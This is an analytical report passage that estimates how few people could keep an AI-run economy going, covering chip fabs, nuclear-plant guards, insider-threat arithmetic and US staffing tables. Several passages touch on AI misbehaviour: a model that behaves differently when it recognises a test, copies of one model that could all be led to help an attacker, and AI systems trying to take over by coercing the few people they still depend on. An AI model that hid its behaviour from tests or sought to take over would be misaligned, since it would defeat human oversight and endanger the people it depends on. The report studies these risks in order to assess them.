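If each settler has 2,500 hours available and spends 1,500 of them on individual needs, and the shared work takes 110,000 hours, the minimum n is 110. These inputs are invented to reproduce Salotti's total, but any such total is sensitive to its inputs. If individual needs rise to 2,000 hours, the minimum doubles to 220, and at 2,400 hours it is 1,100. If individual needs stay at 1,500 hours but the settlers want a factory that takes 2,000 people to run, at 2,500 hours each, the shared work grows by five million hours and the minimum rises from 110 to 5,110, not counting the work of building the factory's machines.

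Salotti's figure is low because his settlers only have to survive, with tools and goods far simpler than those of a modern country. So it does not contradict Stross, who wanted to keep airliners and phones. Counting hours also addresses only part of the problem Stross raised, because 110 people might have enough time for all the work but not know how to do some of it.

### Skill that nobody has written down

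Some of the knowledge that keeps machines running is tacit, meaning that people have not written it down and may not be able to. If most skill were tacit, a niche field could not rely on manuals to train replacements and would have to keep enough experts to teach them in person.

Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, brought a theory from anthropology into the discussion of Stross's estimate. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had the simplest toolkit ever recorded in a living society, and archaeologists have found that their ancestors had more tools. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained this with a model in which learners copy their teachers imperfectly. Skills then decline unless a few people become exceptionally good and others copy them, and a large population is likely to have more such people. Farrell found the idea plausible but noted that it rested more on modelling than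 on evidence.

His readers doubted that it applies to a society with books. One pointed out that the first person to build any machine had no manual, so people with a manual should manage too. Another replied that the first builder was surrounded by other experts and had only one new thing to work out. That reply seems right for a country that lost many specialities at once, but if it lost only one, the first reader would probably be right.

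Workers in chip factories would be hard to replace, and these factories matter more than most to an economy that runs on AI. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

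Ajeya Cotra replies that AI companies could train their systems on this knowledge beforehand, and would want to, because automating the work would be profitable. Alternatively, she argues, AI could come to learn well enough to start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Staffing figures fit Lee's suspicion that factories have already automated most routine tasks and need people mainly because machines sometimes have to be fixed. Advanced chip factories are among the most automated in the world, with machines that carry the silicon wafers from one process to the next. Yet when TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the most advanced chips, agreed in 2024 on US subsidies for three factories in Arizona, the plan was for about 6,000 direct jobs. That is 2,000 per factory, or 40 times the staff of a typical data centre. It excludes construction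 workers, suppliers of gases and chemicals, and engineers whom the makers of the machines send to keep them running. The total doesn't show how many of the 2,000 are needed for their knowledge and how many for manual work.

Cotra's first reply is strongest for knowledge that leaves a record. An AI can learn from a machine's logged settings and the factory's measurements of the resulting chips. It has less to learn from when a technician recognises a failing pump by its sound, unless the sound is recorded. Clara Collier, who interviewed the two, noted that chip-making also depends on many thousands of components from other industries, where there may be less incentive to train an AI on each job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over much of that work, as general language models took over many kinds of writing. If they don't, small suppliers of specialised parts, such as a particular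 valve, might be the last to keep their human experts.

Even a very intelligent AI would have to wait for the results of trial and error. A wafer takes about three months to pass through all the steps in an advanced factory, so a restart that needed 20 rounds of correction, each depending on the result of the last, would take five years. An AI could shorten this by testing steps separately, running many trials in parallel and choosing them better than people would. Lee's estimate of decades therefore looks too pessimistic for a very capable AI with working machines, but a restart within weeks is also hard to believe.

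Lee's scenario is harsher than anything a company would plan, because all the experts vanish on the same day. With gradual automation, an AI could work beside them for years and ask them about its mistakes. But the company might dismiss the experts before it discovers what the AI failed to learn. It might then have only a few years to call them back, because former operators can lose touch with a plant in that time, as in Brabazon and Conlin's trial.

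### What AI could replace first

Teaching is a good candidate for automation. New sailors took about two years to train for the Littoral Combat Ship, and many sailors on USS Freedom, one of these ships, complained that the courses had not prepared them. They also spent about an hour a day training at sea, which the Navy had not included in their planned workday. An AI with detailed information about the ship could have taught both the sailors and the new contractors while they worked.

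In the niche of 500 experts, cutting the training from five years to one would reduce the number of trainees from 125 to 25 and the number of teachers from 12 or 13 to two or three. The whole niche would shrink by only 17 percent, because the 500 experts would remain. But their employer could replace them much faster, which would weaken any power they had over it. Lee imagines an extreme version in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Such an economy would still need many workers, but almost no individual worker would be difficult to replace.

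Diagnosis is also fairly easy to do off-site. GAO reports that the Navy has bought data from some manufacturers that lets it investigate a fault remotely before flying a technician out. One AI could do this for every ship at any hour. That would avoid the delays caused by the time difference between the Navy's support staff in San Diego and Singapore, which were bad enough that the Navy gave some of the reporting back to the crew.

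An AI repairing equipment needs the same technical data as a human mechanic. The Maritime Executive reports that manufacturers' control of parts, tools and data still delays repairs to several kinds of Navy equipment. A manufacturer that keeps its manuals secret can prevent the customer's AI or mechanics from making repairs. An owner who replaced its repair staff with AI might therefore become more dependent on a few suppliers.

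Planning offers smaller gains. Better software might have predicted that Freedom would need 18 refuellings at sea, not the seven the Navy scheduled, or got spare parts to Singapore on time. It would have been less help with the repairs. In a sample of 18 maintenance orders for the class, GAO counted 651 change requests caused by unplanned work. The Navy judged that it could not have planned for 52 percent of them, for example because somebody had to inspect the ship first. Sensors can reduce such surprises. On Freedom they monitored air compressors that had often failed before, so that the Navy could replace them in time, but people still had to do that work.

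People will have to be on site to open machines, change parts, clean, and treat corrosion until robots can do these jobs reliably in cramped and unfamiliar places. Lee expects many tasks to reach a stage where a robot does 99 percent of the work and a person has to be there for the rest. He argues that if a mine in Chile supplies an essential material, somebody has to be at that mine.

This means the last percent of the work can require more than one percent of the staff. A mine with 20 posts staffed around the clock has about 98 employees, at 4.9 per post. If robots took over 99 percent of the work, only a fifth of one post's work would be left. If that work could not wait, the mine would have to keep a whole post filled, with about five employees, so it would cut its staff by 95 percent rather than 99. If the work could wait, a travelling team could serve several mines, as the Navy's contractors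 served its ships, but each mine would stand idle until the team arrived.

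## Guards and trusted insiders

A mine that needs only five employees is as tempting to a thief or saboteur as it was with 98, so it still needs guards. The guards then become trusted insiders, like the operators they protect. A small crew has fewer people who could turn against their employer, but each can usually do more damage.

### More guards than operators

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, reports in *Security* that nearly 9,000 armed officers protect American nuclear plants. About 5,200 people operate the reactors, so there are roughly seven guards for every four operators. PSPA's *Nuclear Power Plant Security* gives an older count of about the same total across 62 sites, or 145 guards per site. If it takes 4.9 employees to staff one post around the clock, about 30 guards are on duty at each site at a time.

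Federal rules account for about half of a nuclear plant's guards. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, as it stood in July 2026, requires at least ten armed responders at all times, with no other duties that could interfere. Each plant also needs an operator in each of two alarm stations, someone to direct the security force, and someone in a bullet-resisting booth to control the last point of entry. Filling these 14 posts around the clock takes about 69 employees, compared with a legal minimum of about 20 licensed operators for a single reactor. Even if software replaced all the operators, the plant would still need about 69 guards.

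A plant may need more than ten responders, depending on the attack it must be able to defeat, which regulators call the design basis threat. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) describes the choice of this threat as a political process that weighs the plants' costs against the risk society will accept. The details are secret, but the version adopted in 2003 reportedly assumed far fewer attackers than the four teams of four or five who struck on 11 September 2001. A government could therefore cut or double the number of guards without any change in technology.

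New equipment has not replaced many guards so far. Industry data presented by Perkins (2019) show that nuclear companies invested about $2.2 billion in security between 2009 and 2012, around the deadline for new federal requirements. Annual security operating costs peaked at $1.02 billion in 2011 and were only 11 percent lower in 2017, although several reactors had closed by then. About 70 percent of the operating budget went on staffing. Modernisation can even add guards. The Stimson Center's *Securing the Future* (2026) predicts that new nuclear weapons will require more security personnel at more Air Force bases.

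Sensors are also of little use if nobody responds to them. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters set off several alarms as they got through four fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of nuclear weapons. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) explains that a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and that the cameras for checking them had not worked for months. The guards had apparently grown tired of checking.

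American nuclear plants may soon have more freedom to decide how many guards they employ. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* proposed replacing detailed security rules with general performance standards. The commission's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* that the existing rules reflected the threats and technologies of the past. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* says that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on the local police. This would reduce a plant's payroll, but the plant would need police who could arrive in time.

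The NRC doesn't seem to expect mass dismissals. It estimates that the whole package, which also reduces random drug testing for most employees, would save $45 million to $52 million a year. Dividing 70 percent of the 2017 security budget by 9,000 guards gives about $71,000 per guard. Even if all the savings came from cutting guards' jobs, that would mean only about 700 fewer guards.

The NRC is also handing over the mock attacks that test a plant's defences, and by 2028 the plants will lead these drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Such drills can be rigged, as they were at Y-12. The contractor that guarded the site earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in security exercises, but managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target,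 and some guards had disabled the sensors that registered hits from the mock weapons. A guard force that is too small could easily pass a test rigged in this way.

### The people behind an unmanned aircraft

Robots might take over some of the guards' work, but military drones show that unmanned machines can still need many people. When the US Air Force still flew the Predator, keeping one patrol of Predators or the larger Reapers going around the clock took about 170 people, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*. A patrol by the Global Hawk, a high-flying surveillance drone, took about 260, including some 160 analysts to interpret the images. A Predator patrol normally used four aircraft, the magazine reported in 2008. Predator and Reaper crews at one time flew 60 patrols around the clock, according to Creech Air Force Base. At 170 people each, those patrols would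 have taken 10,200 people.

Few of the 170 were at the controls. A Predator had a pilot and a sensor operator, and filling both seats around the clock takes about ten employees, or 6 percent of the total. A second crew for take-offs and landings would perhaps double that share. An aircraft that flew itself would still need the mechanics, the communications staff and the people who studied its pictures.

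The drones also created work. In 2008 the Predators supplied ground forces with more than 13,400 hours of video a month. Just watching all of it once would have occupied about 90 people, each working 150 hours a month.

AI that interpreted images could therefore replace more people than AI that flew the aircraft. Without its analysts, a Global Hawk patrol would shrink from 260 people to 100. It is unclear how much newer, more autonomous aircraft have reduced the total. The Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a fighter, with one pilot directing several of them, but this doesn't reduce the number of mechanics each aircraft needs. Guard robots would probably also need people to repair them, check their alarms and decide when they could use force.

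### Guards as a risk

Adding guards can make a site less safe, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Guards may shirk because each relies on the others, and managers may take more risks because they feel protected. A single fault can also defeat the whole force, for example if one guard is working for the attackers.

Bunn tested how much the argument depends on its numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If each guard has an independent chance of stopping an attack, two guards together are 84 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective and six are useless. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value. Five guards are then 92 percent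 effective, and ten are still 85 percent effective. Nobody has published data showing which assumption is closer to reality, though Bunn suggested mock attacks could supply some.

He also pointed out that a traitor matters less in a large force. If three outsiders attack five guards and one guard changes sides, the fight is four against four. With 20 guards, it is 19 against four.

In a database of crimes at guarded non-nuclear sites, cited by Bunn and Sagan, guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts. Any count of the trusted people at an automated site therefore has to include the guards.

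### The chance of a hostile insider

Suppose that n people have access to a system, and each has a chance p of turning hostile in a given year. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them turns hostile is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

and the probability that at least two do is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is 0.1 percent, or one person in a thousand each year, the results are:

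| People with access | At least one hostile | At least two hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |

The second column matters if one person can do the damage alone, and the third if it takes two. The small crew looks much safer by either measure, though the risk builds up over time. A crew of 50 has a 39 percent chance of having at least one hostile member over ten years.

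The 0.1 percent is an assumption and could be far from the true rate. Bunn and Sagan cite an NRC study that found 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at reactors and reactor construction sites between 1974 and 1980, most of them attributed to insiders. If all such American sites together had 100,000 workers in an average year, which is a guess, there was one act per 22,000 worker-years, or about 0.005 percent per worker each year. At that rate, a crew of 1,000 would have a 5 percent chance of including a hostile member each year, and a crew of 50 would have about a 0.25 percent chance. But the study could count only discovered damage, and a spy may not cause any damage.

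The formula also assumes that each person has the same access, whatever the size of the crew. Suppose 1,000 employees run 1,000 pumping stations and each can wreck one. If 0.1 percent of employees turn hostile each year, the country loses an average of one station a year. If automation lets 50 employees run the same stations, each can wreck 20. A hostile employee then appears once in 20 years on average, so the average loss is still one station a year. But the stations are lost 20 at a time, which is probably worse because neighbouring stations can cover for one failure more easily than for 20. Cutting the crew reduces the expected harm only if each remaining person's access grows more slowly than the crew shrinks.

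### Why small crews are less independent

People who work together influence each other. Two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, one a long-standing favourite of hers and the other a recent recruit, conspired to assassinate her in 1984. Conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, yet none of the nuclear security experts whom Bunn and Eben Harrell surveyed rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

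Recruitment raises the risk proportionally more in small crews. Suppose a hostile employee succeeds in recruiting a colleague one time in ten, a figure invented for illustration. In a crew of 50, the chance of at least two hostile members rises from 0.12 percent to about 0.6 percent, five times as high. In a crew of 1,000, it rises only from 26 to 30 percent, because a crew that size was already likely to contain two by coincidence. Close friends who always work the same shift might recruit each other more often. If one boss picks the whole crew for personal loyalty, it makes no sense to assume that members turn hostile independently.

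Outsiders can also force insiders to cooperate. In 2004 thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves took two managers' families hostage. Prosecutors charged one of the managers with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Background checks can't prevent coercion, and a small crew makes it easier because criminals have fewer people to identify and locate.

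A small crew also has fewer people to notice that something is wrong. If each close colleague has a 10 percent chance of noticing and reporting a hostile employee, ten colleagues would miss one 35 percent of the time and three would miss one 73 percent of the time. That estimate overstates the larger group's advantage, since people are less likely to report a problem if they expect somebody else to do it.

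### Why organisations miss the signs

Insiders often show warning signs. In a study of people who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97 percent had worried a supervisor or colleague beforehand. Bunn and Sagan argue that organisations fail to act on them because reporting is troublesome and because managers assume that their own carefully selected staff include no traitors.

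The most detailed example is Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had openly defended suicide bombers for years. Two offices of a terrorism task force each thought the other was following his emails to a radical cleric. His superiors gave him good evaluations. Removing him would have been slow and difficult, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and they knew he would soon transfer to another base. A minimum crew would give managers the same incentive to look away, since every member would be hard to replace.

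Routine also creates security gaps that insiders know about and can exploit. At a Russian institute that Bunn visited, people leaving the vault that held weapons-grade material had to pass two radiation detectors. Every Thursday, staff switched off the more sensitive one because work in the building next door triggered it.

Automation can create a motive for sabotage. In the study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of the attacks followed a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. An employer that cuts a crew from 1,000 to 50 gives 950 people a reason to resent it. If each person's chance of turning hostile rises to 1 percent for a year, about nine or ten will. The employer can cancel their passwords and passes, but many of the saboteurs in the study had created ways into the system that their employers did not know about. The danger may therefore be greater while a crew is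 shrinking than in the years before or after.

It can be impossible to tell who carried out an attack. In August 2014 somebody drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine of Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor. This badly damaged the turbine and kept the reactor shut for more than four months. The culprit almost certainly had authorised access, but the case remains unsolved. With a small crew there might be fewer suspects, but it would be harder to suspend them. A site with 1,000 employees could send 30 suspects home and keep running, while a site with 50 probably could not.

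### The NSA's plan to cut 90 percent

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried to reduce the insider threat by trusting fewer people. Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked its secrets in 2013, was one of about 1,000 system administrators who ran its computers. Two months after the leak, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said automation would let it cut about 90 percent of them, according to The Fiscal Times. If each administrator had a 0.1 percent chance of turning hostile in a given year, going from 1,000 administrators to 100 would lower the yearly chance of at least one doing so from 63 to 9.5 percent.

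The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that the NSA could do this. In *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* (2013), he asked whether any administrator believed that 90 percent of the job could be automated, and predicted that an agency with so many computers would always need thousands of trusted people. But he agreed with the aim, and in *Protecting Against Leakers* he called limiting the number of trusted people the best defence, though he thought Alexander was doing it too late.

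In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had introduced after the leak. The agency had reviewed its administrators and withdrawn special access from those who did not need it. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), a news article on the report, says the NSA cut the number of administrators. The published report blacks out the figures, so it is impossible to tell how close the NSA came to a 90 percent cut.

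The wider group of people with special access to NSA systems did not shrink. Before the leak, the agency did not know how many there were, and it later could not produce the spreadsheet behind its first estimate. In the summer of 2013 it withdrew access from some of them and made them reapply by email. It then reported the lower number as a reduction, although the number rose steadily as people regained access. Similarly, the number of employees who could copy data to removable devices such as memory sticks grew for a year after the NSA declared a cut.

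NSA officials replied that they had acted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no set of measures could remove all the risk. Both points are reasonable. The audit shows how an organisation can report a smaller trusted group while people who need access to do their jobs keep getting it back, though it doesn't show that automating administrators' work is impossible. The NSA had no reliable list of the people with access, which a country would need to support a claim that only 50 people could access a critical system.

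### The two-person rule

The NSA also introduced a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take a sensitive step together, in this case entering a data centre or machine room. The rule was only partly in place by 2016, and auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. Two people who go in together to do different jobs can easily stop watching each other.

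Nuclear plants apply the two-person rule in several ways. The operator in one alarm station can't switch off a sensor unless the operator in the other agrees. If there is a credible threat to a plant, everyone in its vital areas, such as the reactor control room, must stay in another person's sight. The security supervisor and the operations manager on duty must both agree before anyone unlocks the equipment that moves fuel containing plutonium. This last arrangement is probably the strongest, because the two people have different bosses and different jobs. Russian guards of nuclear weapons use a three-person rule.

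The main cost of two-person control is staff. Schneier notes that the rule can double personnel costs, and Bunn adds that a small group may not have enough people to follow it.

Security therefore sets a minimum crew size. If software did everything at a site except approve sensitive steps, which can come up at any hour, the site could run with five approvers, but a two-person rule would raise that to ten. If the steps could wait until office hours, two approvers and a couple of substitutes might be enough. The second approver could also work remotely and serve several sites, as Waymo's assistants serve many cars, but would then see only what the first person or the software showed them.

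A two-person rule is worth having even if it doubles the crew and so adds people who might turn hostile. With 50 people who can each act alone, the yearly chance of at least one hostile member is 4.9 percent. With 100 people who must act in pairs, the chance of at least two hostile members is 0.46 percent, or about 1.4 percent if a hostile member recruits a colleague one time in ten. The two would also have to be able to approve the same step.

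A two-person rule can also delay urgent action. If each of two people is available 95 percent of the time, both are available only about 90 percent of the time. A sensible rule would let one person stop a dangerous machine but require two to restart or alter it. American nuclear rules similarly let a single senior operator approve the suspension of security measures in an emergency if public safety requires it. An insider could abuse this exception, for instance by creating the emergency.

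### Copies of one model

An AI system that replaced some of these employees would remove part of the risk, because it has no family to kidnap and is much easier to test. Bunn and Sagan point out that insider protections are very difficult to test realistically, because the tests can endanger the testers and staff behave differently when they know about them. A company can put a model through thousands of simulated thefts, and the results apply to every copy, provided the model doesn't also behave differently when it recognises a test.

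Copies of one model share its flaws. Suppose 50 copies do the work of 50 employees, and each year there is a 0.1 percent chance that someone finds an instruction that makes the model help an attacker. If 50 people each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of helping an attacker, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 4.9 percent. For the copies, that chance is only 0.1 percent, but all 50 would help the attacker at once.

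A two-person rule does nothing against a flaw like this if both approvers are copies of the same model. If two independent people each have a 0.1 percent chance of turning hostile in a given year, the chance that both do so that year is one in a million. For two copies that always fail together, it is one in a thousand. Real copies do not always fail together, since they may have different instructions and see different information. But if even half of a model's failures came from shared flaws, a joint failure would be about 500 times more likely than with the two people. This is Sagan's problem of a single fault that defeats the whole guard force. Ghaffarzadegan simulated it in *How a System Backfires* and found that adding guards can make a site less secure when such faults exist.

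Using models from two developers would help, though they may have been trained on much of the same data and could share some weaknesses. Pairing a model with a person would give more independence, if the person actually checks the model's recommendations. Either way, the employees who can alter a model would need closer watching than anyone at the sites it runs, because a change by one of them could affect every site at once.

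## How many people a whole economy would need

In a 2026 interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra asked whether a thousand non-specialists, directed by AI through earpieces, could run an economy that kept a population of AI systems going. Timothy B. Lee thought it would take tens of millions of people.

Cotra's and Lee's figures differ partly because they pictured different economies. Cotra's thousand people would work alongside millions of robots, like the few people in today's most automated factories who pick things up and put them down. Her economy has to supply the AI with chips and electricity, but it doesn't need restaurants. Lee pictured a modern society with all its products. He later said that his figure of tens of millions might instead be millions or hundreds of millions. Tens of millions is about 1 percent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, and Lee also expects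 robots to leave about 1 percent of many tasks to people.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of dependence and track the number as it falls. She thinks it matters a great deal whether the number is a million or a thousand. If AI systems needed at most a few thousand people when they tried to take over, they would have to coerce or win over only a small group.

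### Scattered, irregular work

Even if they agreed on the size of the economy, Cotra and Lee would disagree about whether general-purpose robots will be able to do irregular work in scattered places, cheaply and without constant repair. Lee's examples of such work include logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them.

He has two doubts. The human hand has many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force, which is much harder for robots than dancing. The body also works for decades and heals its own cuts, while a prototype robot may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. He also distrusts forecasts about machines in the physical world. Six years before the interview, he saw Starship's delivery robots working well on a university campus and wrote that they seemed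 about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

Cotra thinks robots are not very useful yet mainly because the software controlling them isn't good enough. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, agrees. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. Since a skilled person can do this much with a hook, a robot with good enough software may not need a humanlike hand.

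That is a good answer to Lee's first doubt but not to his second, because the amputee example doesn't address how much maintenance robots need. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks of continuous work. Suppose instead that the robot runs for a week (168 hours) and then needs eight hours of repair by a person. One person working around the clock could keep only 21 such robots running. For a thousand people to maintain millions of robots, the robots would have to repair each other or run much longer between repairs.

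Direct evidence is limited so far. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most buyers wanted them for research or marketing, since few of the robots could do much useful work. Lee would change his mind if the number of reliable, cheap humanoids grew quickly. If robotics advanced but companies built few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that specialised machines still needed people beside them to carry parts and make repairs. Cotra would watch the quality of robot hands and how many steps in making chips and electricity still involve people.

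### An estimate for the United States

Employment statistics make it possible to put rough numbers on the disagreement. The crew in this estimate has to keep ten essential American industries running for ten years, at today's output and about today's level of risk. These industries now employ 4.7 million people, or fewer than 3 percent of the country's workers:

| Industry | Jobs |
|---|---|
| Power (with gas and private water utilities) | 612,000 |
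| Water and wastewater (operators only) | 131,000 |
| Oil refining | 109,000 |
| Pipelines | 58,000 |
| Ports and shipping | 170,000 |
| Rail | 150,000 |
| Telecoms | 559,000 |
| Farming | 2,000,000 |
| Mining, oil and gas | 566,000 |
| Chips and other electronic components | 377,000 |
| Total | 4,732,000 |

Most of these figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics payroll survey for October 2026, but some rows needed guesswork. The survey has no separate row for ports, so the table adds an assumed 100,000 port jobs to 70,000 in shipping. The survey also leaves out farms. The bureau expects farming, fishing and forestry occupations to lose 25,200 jobs, or 2.5 percent, between 2024 and 2034, which implies about a million jobs in 2024. That excludes most farmers, whom the bureau classes as managers, so the table adds another million for them. The water row is the bureau's count of operators.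 It includes a few who also appear in the first row, but not the repair crews of city water departments.

The estimate has five parts:

crew = (control rooms + hands-on work + suppliers) × (1 + training) + guards

**Control rooms.** Suppose the ten industries have 25,000 sites that need operators at all hours, with an average of two posts per site. At 4.9 employees per post, that is 25,000 × 2 × 4.9, or 245,000 operators. The known figures for power, water and refining add up to about 192,000, which leaves about 53,000 for the other seven industries. The number of sites is a guess chosen to fit those figures.

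**Hands-on work** covers mobile repair crews, miners, train drivers, farm workers and everyone else who works directly on the equipment or the land. The estimate counts all 2 million farm jobs and 60 percent of the other jobs outside control rooms, for a total of 3.5 million. It leaves out the remaining million or so, who work in offices, although a real company would need some of them.

The ten industries also rely on suppliers in trucking, heavy construction, chemicals, metals, machinery and electrical equipment, which together employ 7 million people. If half of the suppliers' work serves the ten industries, the count rises by 3.5 million.

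**Training.** In the earlier example, a niche of 500 experts had 25 people starting each year, or 5 percent of the workforce. If training takes two years and there is one teacher for every ten trainees, the trainees and teachers add 11 percent to the crew.

**Guards.** Suppose 2,000 of the sites are important enough for four guard posts each. Staffing those posts would take 39,200 guards, and nuclear plants already employ nearly 9,000 of them.

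The three cases make different assumptions about technology. In the first, every site matches today's best practice, which halves the number of control-room posts, hands-on workers and suppliers. Staffing at automated port terminals and large refinery units supports this halving, but applying it to farms and mines is a large extrapolation.

In the second case, AI runs the control rooms and one person supervises ten sites, but people still do all the hands-on work. AI also does the teaching and cuts training to a year. In the third, robots do the hands-on work as well, and one person looks after 100 robots or 100 sites. Each robot then needs 1 percent of a person's time, which is roughly what Lee's last 1 percent would mean if the work could be shared out perfectly.

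| | Best practice everywhere | AI in all control rooms | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control rooms | 122,500 | 12,250 | 1,225 |
| Hands-on work | 1,750,000 | 1,750,000 | 17,500 |
| Suppliers | 1,750,000 | 1,750,000 | 17,500 |
| Training | 398,000 (11%) | 176,000 (5%) | 1,800 (5%) |
| Guards | 39,200 | 39,200 | 39,200 |
| Total | 4.1 million | 3.7 million | 77,000 |
| Share of US jobs | 2.4% | 2.2% | 0.05% |

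Putting AI in every control room lowers the total by only 8 percent, mostly through faster training. There are too few operators for their removal to matter much. There is probably enough AI to replace them, at least in number. Epoch AI roughly estimated that, on 2025 hardware, OpenAI alone could run about 7 million "digital workers", each handling as much text as a person, on tasks that AI could already do. The estimate ranged from 400,000 to about 300 million, and even the low end exceeds the 245,000 operators counted in this report.

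Capable robots would lower the total by another 98 percent. About 700,000 of them, working around the clock at human speed, could replace the 3.5 million hands-on workers and suppliers in the second case. If demand for robots took off at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Factories might therefore build enough robots within a few years of somebody designing one that could do the work. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether anybody can design one.

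### Which inputs matter

Many of these inputs are guesses, so it helps to know which of them could change the answer. Doubling each one in turn raises the total by the following amounts:

| Input doubled | Best practice everywhere | AI in all control rooms | Capable robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites, or posts per site | 3% | under 1% | 2% |
| Hands-on work | 48% | 49% | 24% |
| Suppliers | 48% | 49% | 24% |
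| Length of training | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Guards | 1% | 1% | 51% |
| Share of work that robots leave to people | – | – | 48% |

The number of sites is one of the least certain guesses, but it has little effect on the totals. Raising the relief factor from 4.9 to 5.5 would add less than 1 percent to the first two totals and 6 percent to the third. The assumptions about hands-on work and suppliers matter far more. If best practice saved no labour on farms, for example, the first two totals would each rise by more than a million.

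Guards make up half of the crew in the third case because the estimate keeps their number fixed while robots do nearly everything else. A government that trusted robots to guard its power stations would need about 38,000 people, while one worried about sabotage might double the guards and need about 116,000.

The table's largest omission is probably foreign suppliers, from whom the United States buys most of its advanced chips and many other parts. The table also leaves out the 1.8 million people who work in American food manufacturing, and the doctors and teachers the crew and their families would need. Stross's guess of 100 million includes all these kinds of workers.

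### What a thousand people could do

Reducing the hands-on workers and suppliers from 3.5 million to 1,000 would require robots to do 99.97 percent of their work. At Lee's 99 percent, 35,000 people would remain. Each additional nine, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, divides the number of people remaining by ten. Lee points out that Waymo's software already handled about 99 percent of cases correctly ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99 percent. He is sceptical of Cotra's figure of 1,000 people for essentially the same reason.

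His other argument, that the remaining work is too spread out for a small group, is weaker than it sounds. A thousand employees can keep about 204 people on duty at all times. If they were spread evenly over the 3 million square miles of the mainland United States, each would cover a square about 120 miles on a side. A driver starting from the middle could reach most of that square within two hours. If each call took four hours, including the drive, the 204 could handle about 1,200 calls a day nationwide.

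That could be enough if the robots seldom needed help and repairs could wait. If faults were so urgent that each of the 25,000 sites needed somebody there day and night, staffing them would take 122,500 people, even if they had almost nothing to do. The total for the third case would then be about 206,000 instead of 77,000. Spare equipment could reduce the crew as much as better robots would, because a site with a second pump doesn't need the first one repaired within two hours.

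### The least automated tenth

When companies automate some jobs far more than others, the least automated ones soon make up most of the total. Suppose automation cuts 90 percent of an economy's jobs by 99 percent, and the other 10 percent by half:

90% of jobs × 1% left = 0.9% of the workforce  
10% of jobs × 50% left = 5.0% of the workforce

The economy still needs 5.9 percent of its workforce, and 85 percent of those people are in the second group. In the United States, which had 170.3 million jobs in 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the total would be about 10 million people. Fully automating the first group would lower the share by only 0.9 percentage points, while cutting the second group by 60 percent instead of half would lower it by 1 point. Estimates of the minimum workforce should therefore focus much more on the mundane jobs that still need people than on impressive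 examples of automation.

Binder uses similar arithmetic to reach a more optimistic conclusion. He argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. He thinks somebody would probably have automated the last task by then too. This is a good reason to expect growth, provided people can retrain and are willing to move. But if output stayed the same, one task in 20 could still take 5 percent of the workforce, or 8.5 million Americans, which is far more than a small crew.

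### Zero

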